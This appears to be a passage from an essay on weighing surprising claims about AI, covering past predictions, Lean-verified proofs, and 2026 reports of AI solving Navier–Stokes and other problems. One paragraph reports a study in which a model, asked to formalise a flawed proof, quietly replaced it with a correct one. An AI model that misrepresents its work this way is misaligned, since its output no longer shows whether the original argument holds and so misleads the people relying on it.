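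Anyone who denies that the data are as reported is claiming that somebody invented, altered or miscopied something, as Price believed Soal had. They should be able to name the record that would settle the matter, such as the original files, and agree to withdraw the charge if that record is sound.

People who accept the data but expect an ordinary explanation are predicting that the effect will disappear in a better test. Most physicists took this view of the faster-than-light neutrinos. Anyone who takes it should say which test they have in mind and what result would convince them that the effect is real.

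In the 2007 essay *I Defy the Data!*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, defended openly rejecting some surprising results. Someone had shown him a study in which women having fertility treatment became pregnant about twice as often if strangers prayed for them. He replied that he was keeping his theory and that the experiment was wrong, without accusing anyone or guessing at the fault. He argued that scientists who feel unable to say this openly attack the researchers or quietly ignore the result instead. He also thought that repeating an experiment should be a high priority if its result is worth defying. Serious doubts later emerged about whether the study had been conducted honestly, but his position hadn't depended on them.

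Defying the data is easy to abuse. A person can predict that a result will fail some future test without risk of being proven wrong if nobody ever runs one, so someone who keeps defying results without naming a test is back to simply dismissing them.

### The record of "cannot" and "soon"

Past predictions about AI can help to set a prior, as long as they name a task and a date.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in a report for the RAND Corporation that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of the time, not the limits of computers, but people still tell the story as a sceptic's humiliation. On his reading, the statement was reasonable when he made it but out of date within two years.

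In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text explains this. Within about a year and a half, OpenAI's chatbots were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

Also in 2022, Gary Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software could verify. That date is still three years away.

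Enthusiasts' predictions about AI have been no more accurate. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match forty years later. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later hospitals were still training them. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised that over a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but there were none that year.

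Six famous examples cannot give a failure rate, because most of them are famous for being mistaken. Lists of refuted sceptics are also biased, because someone can refute an open-ended "never" by producing the thing, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Apart from the few that somebody later proves, every such claim with a known outcome is therefore wrong, and this would be true even if most "never" claims were right. Predictions that AI will do something "one day" have the opposite bias, because they can succeed but never fail.

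A fair sample would consist of claims with deadlines, collected before anyone knew the outcomes. Suppose it held 100 claims that AI would not do a certain thing within five years, and 30 proved wrong. Someone who looked only at the refuted claims would see 30 errors out of 30, but the whole sample would justify giving the next such claim a 70% chance of being right.

The Forecasting Research Institute records experts' forecasts before the results are in, which makes them better evidence of how well experts predict AI progress than any list of anecdotes. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to raise the prior for a report of a high test score, but a much weaker reason to expect robotaxis on schedule.

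### How quickly "current models cannot" goes out of date

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. The claim that current models could hardly play these games was true in March but no longer true in October.

One test can't show how quickly AI weaknesses disappear in general, and some last longer. Newer models still failed on large versions of Apple's puzzles a year later. But where a task has a clear score and companies compete on it, anyone relying on a failure more than about six months old should first look for a newer result. A claim that AI can't do something is more useful if it gives the date, the model and the harness, and more useful still if it identifies what is missing. The physicist Edward Witten did this when he guessed that one famous problem in mathematical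 physics was "pretty far off" for AI. He thought that earlier work had given the model something to build on in a related problem, but that nothing comparable existed for this one.

Rapid progress in AI doesn't make a report more credible if the claimed result would exceed a physical limit. An H100 chip has the same maximum speed whichever model wrote the program. Models have improved at tasks that were always possible, so their progress is no evidence that they can exceed such a limit.

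Unproven assumptions are less secure than physical limits or theorems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. Most specialists had believed it, and many arguments that computers cannot do something quickly assume it. If the disproof is right, critics will no longer be able to rely on those arguments, even though no theorem has been proved wrong and the problems might still be very hard.

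### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a flow can break down.

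On 8 September 2026 OpenAI told reporters that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. At first outsiders had nothing to examine, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. The company stood to gain from the claim, and one of its executives had wrongly announced solutions to open Erdős problems a year earlier.

But no theorem ruled the result out. Belief in a singularity had been growing since 2013, when two mathematicians found strong evidence that a simpler set of equations, for fluids without friction, could break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, said everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be solved next. A reader could reasonably have thought the claim was probably false, but not that it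 was impossible. The sensible response was to wait for the proof, since waiting did no harm and took less than a day.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, working together for some 88 hours, proved statements C and D. The agents described a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a shrinking vortex that spins ever faster. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

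It was also unclear whether the model had hidden help. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, using OpenAI's models and others. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that the company or its agents had benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped train the model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that both teams also relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. These facts matter for judging who deserves credit and how much the model can do unaided, but not whether the theorem is true.

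### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* adds that a valid solution must not contain "sorry", the keyword that makes Lean accept an unproved step, and must use only the standard axioms. A proof that meets these conditions all but rules out the most obvious ordinary explanation, a mistake somewhere in a very long argument. A small chance of a bug in the checking software remains, which people can reduce by running several different checkers.

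Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample, and Lean would certify a disproof of the misstated theorem. In the Navier–Stokes case, a formal statement that did not require the force to be smooth would describe an easier problem.

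People have to read the statement to rule this out, and some statements are hard to get right. Reservoir's collection marks its own versions of two Millennium problems as incomplete, so a proof of either would not count. One is the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces has a sound mathematical basis, and whether it has a property called a mass gap. When OpenAI claimed in October to have proved the first part, five outside physicists compared its formal statement with the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. They could confirm what the computer had proved without following the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully and which OpenAI had still not released, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

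Running more checking software cannot replace this comparison. On 20 November Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude and runs to 17 million lines. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checkers. But if the theorem stated at the top of the code did not correctly express the Riemann Hypothesis, every checker would still accept the proof.

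A second gap lies between the Lean code and the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate it with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof, which factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A model told to keep revising until Lean accepts the code is likely to repair or replace a bad argument, so valid code doesn't show that the original proof was correct.

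Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI answers that its models may have found two distinct proofs, and Hansen himself thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

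They also prove that removing the ambiguity from mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Like the results on intractable problems, this one is about every possible text, so it doesn't rule out comparing one paper with one file, as they did. Their examples are still relevant to Marcus's prediction. AI can now produce a checkable proof of a very hard theorem, but faithfully converting an arbitrary written proof is a different task.

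By late November 2026, there was enough evidence to accept that statement C is true, with a small reservation about the formal statement. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, welcomed the solution, and the mathematicians NPR interviewed believed the proof was technically correct. Anyone who wants to use a lemma from the 166-page paper should still check that lemma first. The proof does not show that a fluid can break down by itself, because the breakdown it describes needs an outside force.

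Many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed on 20 November to have solved it, in a 79-page paper that depends on a numerical calculation they had not yet released. If they are right, they have also confirmed OpenAI's conclusion by a separate route, because a force of zero meets the requirement that the force be smooth. Until others can examine the calculation, their claim deserves checking rather than acceptance.

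### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and chosen the results it judged significant.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers and revised 14 others. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the total, but the true error rate could be higher, because few people had read many of the papers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field and thought seven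 were relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

By the end of November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting them would have been a reasonable way to save time, but bad writing is weak evidence that a theorem is false.

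No single verdict fits the whole collection. Someone who wants to know whether AI can prove anything new needs only one sound result, and can choose one with a Lean proof and ask a specialist to check its statement. The three withdrawn papers are irrelevant to that question. A mathematician planning to spend two years building on a result without a Lean proof needs that particular result to be sound. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious error, and the lost work would be worth $200,000, her expected loss is $20,000. Spending $10,000 on a month of checking is worthwhile if it would probably reveal such an error.

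The manuscripts are a poor measure of the model's reliability. OpenAI has not published its prompts or the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, and Sutherland has asked for the failures. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model made them up itself. A model that chooses its own questions may favour those it can answer, so even a complete count of attempts could overstate how well it would do on a mathematician's questions.

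### Signs of a bad dismissal, and of credulity

It is reasonable to change an objection when a new result has answered the old one, but it is a bad sign if the doubter never admits that the old one failed. Someone might have said that no program could find a Navier–Stokes proof, then that the proof must contain a mistake, and then that it doesn't count because it teaches mathematicians nothing. The last complaint is fair, and several people who accept the proof have made it, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem. Credulous readers make a similar mistake when they remain just as sure of a claim after the evidence for it fails, as happened with the Erdős problems.

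It is also a bad sign when a doubter names no test whose result they would accept. Price at least asked for a decisive experiment. An enthusiast who blames every failure on the prompt, the harness or an old version of the model makes the same mistake, unless there are some conditions under which they would count a failure as evidence against their view.

The third sign is a double standard. A doubter may treat one foolish answer to a question about a car wash as proof that a model cannot reason, then demand repetition, a known mechanism and expert approval before believing any of its successes. An enthusiast may publish the one good run in twenty and call the other nineteen accidents. A reader can test for this by imagining the opposite result from the same experiment. If ten attempts are too few to show that a model reliably succeeds at a task, they are also too few to show that it reliably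 fails.
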